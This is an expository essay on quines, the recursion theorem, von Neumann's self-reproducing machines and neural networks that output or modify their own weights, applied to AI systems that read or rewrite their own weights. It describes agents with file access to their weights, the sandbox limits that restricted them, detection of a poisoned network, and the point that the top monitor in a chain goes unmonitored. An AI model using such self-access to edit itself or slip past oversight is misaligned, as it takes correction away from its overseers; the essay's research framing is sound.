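# Quines and self-inspecting programs as a model for AI systems that read their own weights

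## What is a quine, and what could an AI system read of itself?

A quine is a program that takes no input and outputs its own source code without reading its own file. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the logician W. V. O. Quine, who had studied indirect self-reference. Programmers mostly write quines for amusement, but theorists study them because a quine is about the simplest program that works on a complete and correct description of itself. Artificial intelligence has recently produced more complex examples. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a language model the numbers that make up its own neural network and let it change them. Theorems about quines establish what such self-access (a system's ability to read its own code or internal numbers) makes possible and what it doesn't.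 How much of this applies to a neural network depends on what the system reads and how it reads it.

### A program that prints itself

The course notes in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* contain a quine of two lines, in the programming language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The two lines above use one string twice to avoid an infinite regress. If the program were instead a `print` command followed by the program's whole text in quotation marks, that quoted text would have to include the `print` command and a second quoted text, which would have to include a third, and so on.

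Line 1 stores a string under the name `s`. Three marks inside the string have special meanings. The mark `\n` stands for a line break. The mark `%r` is a slot where Python will later insert a value as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and any line break written as `\n`. And `%%` stands for a single percent sign, because Python would treat a lone `%` as the start of another slot.

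Line 2 produces the copy by evaluating `s % s`. The operator `%` uses the string on its left as a template and fills the slot with the value on its right, and here both are `s`. Python copies `s = ` unchanged, then fills the slot with the entire string in quotation marks, which completes an exact copy of line 1. It then copies the line break and the rest of the template, changing `%%` to `%`, which reproduces line 2. The printed output matches the program character for character.

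So Python uses the same string twice, once as a template, whose marks it acts on, and once as data, whose marks it only copies. Hofstadter called this double use "the secret of self-reproducing programs", in a passage quoted in Esolang's *Quine*.

Printing is incidental to the trick. As Arbital's *Quine* points out, any operation that a program can perform on a string, a quining program can perform on its own source code. A small change gives a program that measures itself:

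```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This one prints 50, the number of characters in its own text, counting the line break between the two lines.

### Why opening the file does not count

The one-line Python program `print(open(__file__).read())` also prints its own text, since `__file__` is the script's path. This is cheating by the usual rules. Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* does not allow a quine to "step outside itself", whether by printing the file that contains it or by using a language's built-in means of inspecting a running program.

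The rule matters because the two programs depend on different things. The one-line script needs a disk, permission to open the file, and a file that still holds the text Python loaded. If someone edits the file after the script has started but before it reads the file, the script prints the new text rather than the program that is running. Anyone who controls the folder can therefore change what the script reads. The quine needs none of these things, but it can also print the wrong text. If someone adds a comment to the end of its second line without changing the string, it prints its old text, without the comment. The description inside a quine is correct because its author made it so, and nothing keeps it correct after a change.

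AI systems that read their own weights today resemble the one-line script far more than the quine. They read the weights through a file or tool that someone else set up, so the weights they read may not be the ones that are running. Fan and colleagues deliberately created this mismatch in one experiment. An undamaged model did the reasoning, but every weight its tools returned came from a copy in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. They told the model that some values in the copy were corrupt, but not which ones.

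### Programs, networks and agents

Any program is a string of characters, so another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. The Waterloo notes use Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory, and write each machine as a string that any machine can process, including the machine that the string describes. A function is computable if some program works out its value in a finite number of steps, for every input on which it has a value. For example, the function that counts the characters in a program's text is computable. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which extends the trick of the two-line quine to every computable task that takes a program's text as input.

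A neural network is a program too, with a modest amount of code and an enormous table of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the network turns input into output. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they can change with each input while the weights stay the same. For example, a unit might have weights 0.5 and −2 and replace any negative result with zero. Inputs of 6 and 1 give an activation of 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 1 = 1. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 3 = −5, which the unit replaces with 0.

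A language model is a network that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of activations, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Ordinary software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Fan and colleagues' software drew from the 20 most likely tokens, narrowed further to the smallest group that held 95% of the probability. The resulting text depends on the weights, the prompt and the random draws. The network uses its weights at every step, but they never appear in the text, and nothing in this process gives the network a list of them.

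On its own, a language model only extends text. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it that supplies tools, memory and files, turning it into an agent. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) describes a simple scaffold. Each reply from the model must contain exactly one block, which is either Python code, a request to run the network under study, or a final answer. The scaffold runs the code or network and returns the result as the next message, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

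The word "itself" is ambiguous when applied to an agent. *Imprint Reader* (2026) mentions recent systems that maintain coding agents which edit their own codebases. These agents read and rewrite themselves in one sense, but the code they edit is the scaffold around the model, and Fan and colleagues note that rewriting it doesn't change the weights.

### What there is to read, and by which route

An AI system might read its code, its weights, its activations or its past outputs. It might have this information by construction, as a quine does, or get it through a file, a tool or the network's own connections.

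| | By construction | Through a file or tool | Through the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A quine computes its own text | A coding agent opens its scaffold's files | None: the code is not among the network's inputs |
| Weights | A designer would have to build in a copy, or a recipe for one | A Python session loads the weight file | Weights shape every activation but are not inputs |
| Activations | None: they exist only while the network runs | A tool records hidden states and returns them as numbers | Later layers compute on the activations of earlier ones |
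| Past outputs | None: they do not exist in advance | The scaffold keeps a log | The text so far comes back as input at every step |

The two routes to activations differ more than they appear to in the table. A model's later layers take in the activations of earlier layers, but the model may not be able to put them into words. Experiments such as those in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) test whether it can. The tool route gives the model actual numbers, but from a different run. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, a model could request the hidden states that its weights produce on up to 256 texts. These came from a separate pass over the texts, so they were not the activations the model was using to write the request.

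Past outputs are easy to overlook, but they may be the most useful of the four. In the session that Fan and colleagues trace step by step, their 27-billion-weight model began with a report on its own answers to practice problems. Of those answers, 80.5% had run out of tokens before finishing, while 96% of the finished ones were right. Before opening any of its weights, the model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop. Access to past outputs depends on the scaffold, however. When the conversation in these sessions exceeded 90,000 tokens, the scaffold restarted it with the task, a log of test runs and the model's notes to itself.

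### Reading, understanding and writing

A system reads its weights if it receives the correct values. It understands them to the extent that it can correctly say what they make the network do. Most of the evidence on how well models understand the weights they read comes from models reading other, much smaller networks, which should be easier than reading their own weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools. The model did local arithmetic well. It correctly inferred from the stored statistics that one network had stopped after about three training steps. It also found that another network's ten outputs fell into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the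 outputs, the model still found the two groups, but it named the classes in the order that a famous public dataset uses, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These are mostly single runs of one model, so the error rates mean little, but the pattern is hard to explain if the model had followed the computation from input to output.

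Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, report a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In all 10 runs, Astra was given the weights of small language models as plain text and identified one that an attacker had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Models can understand some networks much more fully. Astra wrote a network to play the video game Breakout, and two models translated its weights into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. That network encodes explicit rules and sets only about 4% of its weights. Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so how well a model can read weights depends a good deal on the network.

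What an AI system can read of itself also depends on its means to calculate. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) treats weight access and computation as separate variables by comparing models that see the weights but have no tools, models with the weights and a calculator, and models with a calculator and only the network's predictions. The last group matters because a system that can run experiments on a network may learn what it does without reading its weights.

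Writing weights is a third ability, and a system can have it without the other two. Fan and colleagues gave the same tools to smaller models of the same family. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found in *WeightBench* that leading agents could read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but could not yet repair language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model did improve a language model, itself, but in five of eight sessions under their stricter protocol it withdrew without submitting an edit.

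Reading and writing are also separate permissions. The sandbox in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) keeps the starting weights read-only and stores edited versions next to them, so an agent can propose a change to a network without altering the original.

### An agent on the machine that stores its weights

All of this can be done on a personal computer. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, installed an open model on a laptop with one command, which saved the weights as a file of about 17 gigabytes in an ordinary cache folder. He quotes Georgi Gerganov, who uses the same model almost daily for small coding tasks, with a light scaffold on a desktop machine. What would the agent have access to if such a scaffold gave it a shell, a program that runs typed commands?

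An AI system with access to the files on the machine it runs on can load its weights in Python and compute any statistics on them. It can also read the source code of its scaffold and server, and any logs they keep. If the machine has enough memory, the system can start a second copy of itself, give it test questions and record its hidden states.

The agent cannot read the activations of its current run, because the server normally returns only tokens. The whole file is also far too long for it to take in as text. It cannot be sure it has found the right file, either. Willison's version was compressed to less than a third of the published original's size, so an agent that downloaded the official weights to study itself would be reading different numbers. If it edits the file, the change may not take effect until someone restarts the server. It understands the numbers only as far as it can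 analyze them with these tools.

Fan and colleagues built a restricted version of this situation. Their model could read and replace most of its weights in a Python session, but the session blocked any code that loaded a model, started another process or used the network, and it disabled the calculations that ordinary training relies on. The model could run itself only by making requests, and it was limited to 20. Its edits affected only these test runs and not the copy that did the thinking, so an unedited copy judged each change. In the repair experiment, the researchers had not blocked access to other files on the disk, which included the original, undamaged weights, but none of the model's code opened those weights.

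Having the file leaves most of the problem unsolved. Can every program obtain its own text without opening a file, or can only two-line toys do so? Could a network contain a list of its own weights if the list were part of the network? Given a complete and correct text, what might a program still be unable to work out about its own behaviour, and would it have good grounds to trust or replace its own reasoning? Logicians have proved answers to several of these questions for idealised programs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can report their own activations, whether training can teach them to explain their own workings, and whether the people who oversee them gain or lose control when a system can inspect itself.

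## How can a program obtain its own source code?

Any program can be rewritten to obtain its own text without opening a file. Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, before general-purpose computers existed. As Moschovakis recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (2010), Kleene fitted the statement and proof into two lines of a short note on another subject. When his students asked how he had found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with a simpler theorem. The proof has four steps, which correspond closely to the parts of the two-line Python quine.

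### Two theorems about numbered programs

Every program text is a finite string, so we can list all possible texts in a fixed order, shorter ones first, and number them from 0. A simple routine converts between the two, so it makes no difference whether a program receives a text or its number.

Logicians write φ_e for the function that program number e computes, so φ_e(y) is the program's output on input y. If the program runs forever on y, φ_e(y) has no value. For a program with two inputs, they write φ_e(x, y). Two programs compute the same function if they give the same outputs on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs. Many program numbers can correspond to one function, since adding a comment to a program changes its number but not what it computes.

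Kleene's form of the recursion theorem is about tasks that take a program text as input:

> For any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = Q(e, y) for every y.

Q is a task with two inputs, a program text x and some data y. Program e receives only y but performs Q with its own text as x. If Q ignores y and returns x, e prints its own text.

Hartley Rogers later proved a theorem about procedures that rewrite programs. Let f be a total computable function, here a procedure that always finishes and turns any program text into another.

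> For any total computable function f, there is a program e such that φ_e = φ_f(e).

The right-hand side is the function that program number f(e) computes. However much f changes the text of e, the new program behaves exactly as e did, so e is a fixed point of f. A fixed point can be useless. For example, if f rewrites every program so that it adds 1 to its output, a program that never halts is a fixed point, because it has no output to add 1 to.

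In Kleene's form, a program works on its own text as data, whereas in Rogers's form an outside procedure handles the text and the program need not compute anything about it. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves each form from the other and warns that some authors confuse them. For example, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, state Rogers's form under Kleene's name. This confusion does little harm in ordinary programming languages, where both forms hold. But *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) cites a 1980 result by Riccardi that some unusual ways of numbering programs have Rogers's fixed points without having Kleene's.

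### The proof, and where each step appears in the quine

Kleene experimented with a simpler theorem, the s-m-n theorem, named after the symbol he used for it. It provides a total computable function S that fixes one input of a program. If r = S(p, x), then φ_r(y) = φ_p(x, y) for every y.

S edits a program's text without running it, so it finishes even when the program would run forever. For example, if a program p reads two numbers, x and y, and prints their product, S produces S(p, 7) by replacing the instruction that reads x with `x = 7`. The new program reads y and prints 7 × y. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) shows that S can be written in a language with no loops or tests.

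The proof of Kleene's form starts from any computable task Q(x, y).

1. Let g(x, y) = Q(S(x, x), y). To compute g, fix the first input of program x to x's own text, then perform the task on the program that results. Both operations are computable, so g is too.
2. Some program computes g. Call it p, so that φ_p(x, y) = Q(S(x, x), y) for all x and y.
3. Let e = S(p, p). This is program p with its first input fixed to p's own text.
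4. Run e on any y. Because e = S(p, p), we have φ_e(y) = φ_p(p, y). By step 2, with p in place of x, this equals Q(S(p, p), y). But S(p, p) is e, so φ_e(y) = Q(e, y).

There is no circle in this. The definition of p mentions only S and Q, so p is complete before e exists.

The quine from the previous section has the same parts:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

| In the proof | In the quine |
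|---|---|
| The task Q(x, y), in this case "return x" | `print`, which outputs the text it receives |
| S(x, x), which fixes an input of x to x's own text | `s % s`, which fills the slot in `s` with `s` in quotation marks |
| p, which computes S(x, x) and then performs the task | The template: `print(s % s)`, preceded by an empty slot for the value of `s` |
| e = S(p, p) | The finished two lines, with the template's own text in the slot |

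The quine takes no input, so nothing in it corresponds to y.

Whoever builds e computes S(p, p) once, and e computes it again each time e runs. In the quine, the programmer wrote line 1 by putting the template into its own slot, and Python repeats that substitution when it evaluates `s % s`.

Rogers's form follows from Kleene's. Given f, let Q be the task "compute f(x), then run the resulting program on y". By Kleene's form, some program e does this with its own text as x, so it behaves like program f(e). To derive Kleene's form from Rogers's, let q be a program that computes any given task Q(x, y), and let f(x) = S(q, x). A fixed point e of this f behaves like S(q, e), which computes Q(e, y). The first derivation requires an interpreter, a program that can run any other program from its text. Jones points out that Kleene's own proof doesn't require one.

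### A program that searches its own text

The 50-character program in the previous section measured its own length and took no input. To use both inputs of Q, let Q(x, y) be the number of times the character y occurs in the text x. The construction gives:

```python
s = 's = %r\nx = s %% s\nprint(x.count(input()))'
x = s % s
print(x.count(input()))
```

The program is 83 characters long, including its two line breaks. Line 2 rebuilds the whole text and stores it in `x`. Line 3 waits for the user to type a character and counts how many times it appears in `x`. If the user types `%`, the program prints 4, for the three percent signs in line 1 and the one in line 2.

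To do a different task, the program needs only a different third line and a matching change inside the string. One of Fenner's exercises is to write a program that compares its input with its own source and outputs "That's me!" if they match exactly. This program would reject a copy of itself with one extra space, even though the copy does the same thing. The method makes programs longer because all the code after line 2 also appears inside the string.

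The rebuilding can also be automated, since Fenner describes a single program that takes any task and outputs the self-reading version. He also proves a double recursion theorem, adapted from Raymond Smullyan, which shows that two programs with different tasks can each work on both its own source code and the other's.

### What built-in access adds

A program can obtain its own source code by using the construction from the recursion theorem. Course notes from the University of Toronto present programs with a hypothetical instruction, `GetSelf`, that returns the text of the program it appears in, and then replace the instruction with this construction. Moschovakis quotes the logician Leo Harrington's summary of how people use the theorem: "You need a number z̃? You got it!" Because the construction always works, readers of the University of Waterloo's notes are allowed to assume that any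 Turing machine has its own description.

So programs that receive their own source as an extra input can't compute any function that ordinary programs can't. A simpler reason is that an ordinary program can store the same text as a constant and do the same computation with it. For example, `print(len(GetSelf))` would print its own length, 19, and `print(19)` gives the same output. The recursion theorem adds that the ordinary program can work on its own text, not just another program's.

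The theorem does not account for the computation this requires. Fenner notes that no Turing machine starts with its own description on the tape, so a self-reading machine must first compute it. When Jones tested this in a language that reads strings one symbol at a time, even small programs needed 20,000 to 40,000 steps before they read their input. The same preparation took a fixed number of steps, regardless of program size, in a language that stores programs as trees and passes them by reference.

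Running time can also grow exponentially when a program repeatedly interprets its own text. Turing machines have no instruction that lets a procedure call itself, but the recursion theorem supplies a substitute. To compute the factorial n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1, a program can obtain its own text, use an interpreter to run that text on n − 1, and multiply the result by n. The interpreted copy does the same, so the interpreters become nested about n levels deep. If each interpreter makes the program it runs ten times slower, a copy inside six nested interpreters runs a million times slower than the original program. Jones and three colleagues encountered this problem in 1989, when their factorial program took exponential time.

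They solved it by changing the language. They added a constant whose value is the text of the running program, and an instruction that hands a program to the interpreter already in use, which avoids the nesting. The factorial program then took time proportional to n. But every program in the language had to run under an interpreter, even if it had no use for its own text. So access to its own source can save a program a great deal of computation without adding any new function, and providing that access takes little work when the surrounding software already has the text.

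### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann arrived at the same construction by asking whether a machine could build a copy of itself. One reason to doubt it was that a machine that builds another seems to need both a complete plan of the product and the equipment to carry out the plan, which would make it more complex than anything it builds.

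Von Neumann's design has three working parts and a description. The constructor, A, reads a description and assembles the machine it describes from a supply of loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, and attach d(A + B + C) to the machine A + B + C. Then:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description.
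2. The controller starts the constructor, which builds a new A + B + C from one copy and uses that copy up.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The offspring has everything it needs to repeat the process. The parent no longer has a description, although it would keep one if the copier made three copies instead of two.

The description covers the three working parts but not itself. Von Neumann later worked out a version on a grid of cells, where a description takes up more than two cells for every cell of the machine it describes, so it can't fit inside that machine. But a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, so the description doesn't need to include a plan of itself. The machine both copies the description and carries it out, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the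 paradox of self-reference. The quine uses its string in the same two ways, with `%r` as the copier.

*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the self-reproducing machine from Rogers's form of the recursion theorem. Let f turn any number y into a program that ignores its input and prints y. If n is a fixed point of f, program n behaves like the program that prints n, so it prints its own number. This captures the logic of von Neumann's machine, but the theorem does not cover how a physical machine finds, moves and joins its parts.

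If an accident changes a working part of the machine but not the description, the offspring does not inherit the change, just as the quine with a comment added to its second line printed its old text. A change in the description does pass to the offspring, which usually can't reproduce if the change affects A, B or C. But von Neumann allowed for an additional part, D, that plays no role in reproduction, and offspring with an altered D can pass the alteration on.

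Von Neumann argued that a machine should copy itself from a description rather than by inspecting its own parts, because probing a working machine can set off other parts and alter what is being recorded. A description does not change while the machine reads it. A quine avoids the same problem because it never examines itself as it runs.

### A program that simulates itself

Kleene's form also applies to tasks that run the text they receive. Let Q(x, y) be the task "simulate program x on input y for at most T steps, and report the result", for some fixed number T. The theorem then gives a program that simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues take this example from a textbook by Nigel Cutland, who named the program "introspection". They compare it to von Neumann's machine. A simulator replaces the constructor, and a component that copies the text and feeds it to the simulator replaces the copier.

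Such a program can't determine its own final answer by this method. Suppose the simulated copy finished within T steps and the simulator spends at least one step on every step it simulates. The real program would then spend at least as long on the simulation as the copy took to run, plus further steps to assemble its text and report the result, so the real run would be longer than the simulated one. But both are runs of the same program on the same input, so they must have the same length. The simulated copy therefore always reaches the T-step limit before it finishes, and the simulation covers only the opening of the program's run. In the language where Jones measured at least 20,000 steps of preparation, a limit of 10,000 would cover only the early stages of assembling the program's text.

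The theorem applies even without the limit T. In Rogers's form, f only has to write the text of a simulator, and it can always finish writing, even if the simulator would never stop. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that T is necessary because f would otherwise not be total. The limit matters in practice because, as Jones observes, the program that Kleene's construction produces without it runs forever, simulating a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on.

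The paper then builds self-improving programs on this basis. It notes that the result proves only that a self-simulating program exists, not that any language model can simulate itself.

### Does complete self-description need an infinite regress?

A complete description of a system has to cover the part of the system that holds the description. It therefore seems to need a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on, in an endless series that no finite system could contain.

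The quine is a counterexample, and the proof of the recursion theorem in the University of Waterloo's notes shows where the chain of descriptions stops. The notes build a Turing machine from three smaller machines that run one after another. The first, a printer, writes a fixed string on the tape. This string describes the other two machines, R and M, but not the printer. R can work out the printer's description from the string, because it is simple to design a machine that prints a given string. R puts this description in front of the string, and M receives the description of all three machines and performs the task. The string serves both as a description of R and M and as the information that determines the printer. The chain stops because R gets the printer's description by a short calculation, so the machine doesn't need a second stored description.

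In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) use a regress to argue for the stronger claim that no agent can be fully aware of itself. They define awareness of a phenomenon as observing it and having a model that predicts it. They assume that an agent has limited computing resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount, and that awareness of a process can lag behind it only by a limited time. From this they argue that no process can be aware of itself, because its awareness would be part of the process. It would then have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on, which would take infinite resources.

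From this, Brcic and Yampolskiy derive a theorem they call limited self-awareness. In what they describe as a proof sketch, they draw an arrow from each process in an agent to every process it is aware of. If no arrow points to some process, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, they treat a connected group of processes as a single larger process, which can't be aware of itself, so the agent is unaware of it.

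The argument's weak point is its assumption that every further level of awareness requires additional work. The quine shows that this is false for descriptions, and it can be false for predictions too. Suppose a program needs 40 megabytes of memory for its task and 1 more to predict its total memory use. It can predict 41 megabytes, which includes the memory for the prediction, without making a second prediction. Brcic and Yampolskiy expect a model to be simpler than the process it models, so they can't object that this prediction leaves things out. They also leave open whether the arrows can form a loop, although a process that is aware of itself would be the shortest possible loop.

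But the quine only partly refutes their conclusion, because it describes a fixed text, while awareness in their sense concerns a running process that changes at every step. In principle, a short description is enough even for such a process, since the text, input and number of steps taken determine everything in the memory of a program that involves no chance. To work out those contents, however, the program would have to simulate itself from the start. If each simulated step takes two real ones, after a million steps the simulation has reached step 500,000 at best, and the gap keeps growing, which breaks the assumption of limited lag. If the program instead uses a simpler model of itself to keep up, it remains unaware of whatever the model omits.

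Fenner takes the opposite view of the recursion theorem. He offers the theorem as a reply to critics of AI who held that humans are self-aware and machines are not, and writes that "machines actually can be made self-aware". That is true if self-awareness means having a complete description of oneself. By that standard the 83-character program above is self-aware, though it makes no predictions about its own behaviour. Even a program that has its own source code may be unable to make such predictions, because the halting problem and Rice's theorem limit what any program can determine from source code, including its own.

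Part of the argument about arrows holds even if a process can be aware of itself. In any finite set of processes where the arrows form no loops, at least one process has no arrow pointing to it. Suppose an agent has one process that writes answers, another that checks the answers and a third that monitors the checker. Then nothing in the agent monitors the third process, and if a fourth were added to monitor it, nothing would monitor the fourth.

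## Can a neural network contain or read its own weights?

An ordinary neural network cannot output all its weights at once, because it has more weights than outputs. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) explains why. The last layer needs a weight for every pair of input and output. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that layer alone has 1,000 weights, but the network can output only 10 numbers. Adding outputs doesn't help, since each new one adds 100 more weights. In practice, two well-known image generators use 1 million and 12 million weights to produce images of 784 pixels.

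A Python quine avoids this problem because it can print text of any length. A network can do something similar by outputting one weight at a time.

### A network that predicts its own weights

Chang and Lipson built a network that takes the number, or coordinate, of one of its own weights and returns that weight. Running the network once for every coordinate produces the whole list of weights.

Chang and Lipson entered the coordinate as a one-hot encoding, a list as long as the list of weights, with a 1 at the chosen position and 0s everywhere else. A plain number would not have worked. A network's output changes only gradually as an input number changes, so it would return similar values for weights 5,001 and 5,002, which may be very different.

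But the input layer then has too many connections. A list of n entries that feeds 100 units needs 100 × n connections, and the network is supposed to have only n weights. Chang and Lipson therefore gave these connections fixed random values, which don't count as weights. The rest of the network has 20,100 weights: two blocks of 100 × 100, and another 100 that lead to the single output.

The network has to return 20,100 numbers, but it depends on about 2 million fixed random numbers (20,100 × 100) that it never returns. Whoever builds a copy must supply the same random numbers, because the weights are useless without them. A Python quine also depends on something it doesn't print, the Python interpreter. But the same interpreter can run other Python programs, whereas these weights work with only one set of random numbers.

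The self-replicating loss measures the network's total error:

> L = Σ (f(c) − w_c)², summed over all coordinates c

Here f(c) is the network's output for coordinate c, and w_c is the weight at that coordinate. A perfect neural quine has a loss of zero. Training is awkward because every adjustment to the weights also changes the correct outputs. Over 100 passes through the coordinates, the loss fell from 90.16 to 32.10, and the typical error per weight (the square root of the average squared error) fell from 0.067 to 0.040. Chang and Lipson acknowledged that a loss so far from zero did not meet their goal of a self-replicator.

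A method called regeneration, which overwrites every weight with the network's own output for it, came much closer to reproducing the weights. Alternating it with ordinary training reduced the loss to 0.86 after ten rounds, a typical error of 0.0065 per weight.

A low loss can be misleading, though. If every weight is zero, the network returns zero for every coordinate, and every answer is exactly right. This "zero quine" is like an empty file, which is a trivial quine in many programming languages because running it prints nothing. Regeneration without training quickly led to the zero quine. With training in between, the weights kept a normal order of magnitude, but regeneration still tended to shrink them. Halving all the weights and outputs would cut the loss to a quarter without improving relative accuracy, so some of the improvement from 32.10 to 0.86 may come from smaller weights rather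 than better copying.

### Why copying competes with other tasks

Chang and Lipson also trained a slightly larger network both to return its own weights and to classify images of handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. Its copying suffered more, as the self-replicating loss fell during the first few passes but then rose because training favoured classifying digits over copying.

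Counting equations helps explain this conflict. A network f with n weights is a quine if f(c) = w_c for every coordinate c, which gives n equations in n unknowns. Such a system typically has isolated solutions, so the equations determine every weight and leave none free for another task.

A network with two weights makes this concrete. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the fixed numbers that stand for coordinates 1 and 2 are 2 and 4. To be a quine, it must satisfy:

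- 2 × w₁ × w₂ = w₁
- 4 × w₁ × w₂ = w₂

There are only two solutions: either both weights are zero, or w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.5. In the second case the network multiplies any input by 0.125, so training it to double a number would break the quine. The nonzero weights are the reciprocals of the fixed numbers in reverse order, so all the information about the weights is in the part that the network doesn't reproduce.

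Counting like this is a guide rather than a proof, because a system of 20,100 nonlinear equations might have whole families of solutions, and a network that only has to be approximately right has some freedom left. A program quine has no such conflict. The character-counting program in the previous section does its task and also has its complete text. Extra code makes a quine longer, but the copying step, `%r`, works on a string of any length. Chang and Lipson's network has no copying step and has to compute each weight from the others, so every weight a designer adds for another task also adds an equation.

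*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) objects that neural quines need outside machinery to train them and to put the returned weights into a new network. Schmidgall instead trained a network to write, character by character, the code of the program that trains it. Once the text is correct, the program saves it as a new file and runs it, and the new program trains another network from random weights. This copies the training procedure but not the network's weights. The program also begins by reading its own instructions into memory, which the usual rules for quines forbid.

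### Networks that can look up their own weights

A designer can give a network a copying step by wiring it to receive its own weights as inputs. Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 1993 in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. The network is recurrent, so its activations at one step feed into the next. Every connection has a binary address. Some units output an address, and at the next step a special input unit receives the weight stored there. Other units output the address of a weight to change and the amount to change it by. A network with 20,100 connections would need 15 units to output an address, because 15 binary digits can distinguish 32,768 connections.

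The value that the special input unit receives is a sum over all connections:

> value = Σ g(d) × w

For each connection, w is its weight and d measures how far its address is from the requested one. The function g is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so the sum is almost exactly the requested weight. Because g is smooth, training can gradually adjust which addresses the network requests.

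Schmidhuber's network can read any of its weights, including those that control the reading, without having to predict them. But it can't hold them all at once. A network of 100 units that all connect to one another has about 10,000 connections and only 100 activations, so it can keep no more than a summary of what it has read. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment, partly because of the amount of computation it would need. The storage needed for training grows with the square of the number of connections, so a network with 20,100 connections would have to store about 400 million numbers.

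*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical version without addresses. At each step, the network multiplies the input by a weight matrix W to get an output, a key, a query and a learning rate. It then multiplies the key and the query, which are both lists of numbers, by W separately and changes W so that the key's result moves closer to the query's. A key with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere would retrieve one column of W exactly, but most keys retrieve a blend of columns. Ordinary training sets only the starting values of W, and after that W's own outputs determine how it changes.

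In tests on six video games, a network with this matrix scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, compared with 15.3 for a similar network that couldn't modify itself. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix in a network that learns a series of tasks. But Irie and colleagues found it hard to interpret the changes the network made to itself, and could tell little beyond the fact that the learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. A network can evidently make good use of its weights without producing a readable description of them.

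*Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (2017) takes a third approach, in which neurons can exchange whole matrices instead of single numbers. One neuron, called Self, outputs the network's current weight matrix, and other neurons can read it or send back changes. This avoids the A × B problem because a single output can carry every weight. Standard language models have none of these mechanisms.

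### The size of a language model's weights

Without such a mechanism, a language model could still receive its weights as text. If it has 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes. Written out at four tokens per weight, they come to 280 billion tokens. A model with a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of a million tokens would have to fill it 280,000 times to read them all.

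A more compact notation would not solve the problem. Even if the vocabulary had a separate token for each of the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit number, the list of weights would still fill 70,000 windows. At four tokens per weight, one window holds 250,000 weights, while a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, a common size in models of this scale, has 67 million.

Models also have trouble reading networks that easily fit in the context window. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457. The larger network would fill less than 2% of a million-token window, so the difficulty probably comes from the calculation rather than the length.

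Astra has also succeeded with larger networks when the question was easier. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises experiments by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which Astra, without tools, correctly named the video game that each of four networks had learned to play. Ahmed points out that the prompts labelled what each input represented, such as obstacles or moving objects, and that the first layer's weights corresponded directly to positions on the game's grid. Astra may therefore have been able to work out much of the answer without following the computation through the network.

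In Ahmed's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle. Ahmed also scrambled the values within each array of one image classifier, which ruined the network. Claude's best guess was still the original network's dataset, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It must have relied partly on clues that scrambling left intact, such as the network's shape.

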